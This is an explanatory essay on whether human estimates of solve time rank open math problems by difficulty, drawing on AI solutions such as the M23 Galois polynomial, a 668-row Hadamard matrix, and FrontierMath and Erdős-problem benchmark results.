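The M₂₃ problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, the Mathieu group M₂₃. This is one of the 26 "sporadic" groups, the basic symmetry groups that belong to no infinite family. *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q* (Jackson, 2026) reports that mathematicians found suitable polynomials for the other 25 between 1984 and 1989, but that M₂₃ remained unsolved for nearly four decades. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* records a guess that mathematicians would need 3–12 months to solve it; 40 years is 40 to 160 times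 as long.

Jackson and five colleagues produced the polynomial in August 2026 with AI's help. The guess and the four decades may both be right, because perhaps nobody worked on the problem full time for most of those years. Checking the guess would require a record of the team's hours, and even that wouldn't show how long they would have needed without AI. One team member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions.

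Another solution seems to have taken very little human time. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. In August, Levent Alpöge announced one with 668 rows, along with matrices for every other size up to 2,000 where one had been missing. Nechita (2026) reports in *New Hadamard matrices* that he credited some "weekend fun" with two colleagues and Claude. Epoch AI had selected the 668-row case as an unsolved research problem that February. Counting only the weekend leaves out what the three people already knew and the computing involved.

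Some problems have no meaningful solve time because they may have no solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the benchmark is unsolvable, often because the object a problem asks for may not exist. If AI systems keep failing an unsolvable problem, their failure doesn't measure how hard it is.

Judgements of the problems have also changed after AI solved them. In July, Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem from *FrontierMath* because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. Epoch AI said this was true regardless of the AI's solution, and it also removed unsolved problems, for other reasons. Still, removing solved problems makes a benchmark look harder in retrospect than it was. Bloom warns that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until somebody found a surprisingly simple proof.

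### Whether rough estimates still rank problems

The best defence of these estimates is that they only need to rank problems roughly correctly. Epoch AI argues that a range from weeks to years is at least slightly informative, even if each guess is poor. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, who helped select the problems, goes further and calls a problem's open status a strong, honest signal of its difficulty.

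Rough guesses of solve time can still rank two problems correctly if the times are far enough apart. Suppose that guesses are typically too high or too low by a factor of five (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) and that the errors are independent. If one guess is twice as long as another, the order will be right about 62% of the time. This rises to 84% for a tenfold difference and 98% for a hundredfold difference. The midpoints of "1–4 weeks" and "3–10 years" are more than a hundredfold apart. But if the guesses are no better than noise, the order will be right only half the time, however far apart they are.

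Results from different tests do follow the expected order, at least roughly:

| Test | Human effort | High AI score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | minutes per question | 97% (GPT-5.5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | short research projects | about 90% (Claude Fable) |
| Riemann-Bench | weeks, according to the authors | 74% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Bloom's 68 Erdős problems | decades without a solution | 3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

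The models and budgets differ, and only the Erdős test requires computer-checked proofs. The biggest drop also comes between problems that people have solved and problems they haven't. That supports Romik's point about open status more than it supports the time estimates, because some of the solved problems took people weeks.

The MIT competition allows a smaller comparison, using one model. Epoch AI's original and adjusted scores imply that o4-mini solved three of the seven general problems and two of the sixteen advanced ones. Here too, the model solved a larger share of the general problems, as expected, but five successes are too few to show how strong the relationship is.

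Within the open problems, the order has been less clear. Epoch AI sorts them into four levels of notability, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". He gives these totals for autumn 2026, counting solutions by AI alone and by people working with AI:

| Level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Solid result | 2 of 18 | 11% |
| Major advance | 1 of 6 | 17% |
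| Breakthrough | 1 of 3 | 33% |

In August, AI had solved no problems in the top two levels, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. By the time of He's count, AI had solved 22% of the problems in the top two levels and 20% in the bottom two. The top two levels contain only nine problems, so these similar percentages could easily hide a real difference. Notable results also aren't always difficult.

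Romik's own forecast shows how quickly expert judgement can become outdated. Around the benchmark's full launch in July, he predicted at least one dramatic AI result within a year, but expected any breakthrough proofs to be fairly short and mostly to involve counterexamples or rare objects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about four months later and was neither short nor a counterexample.
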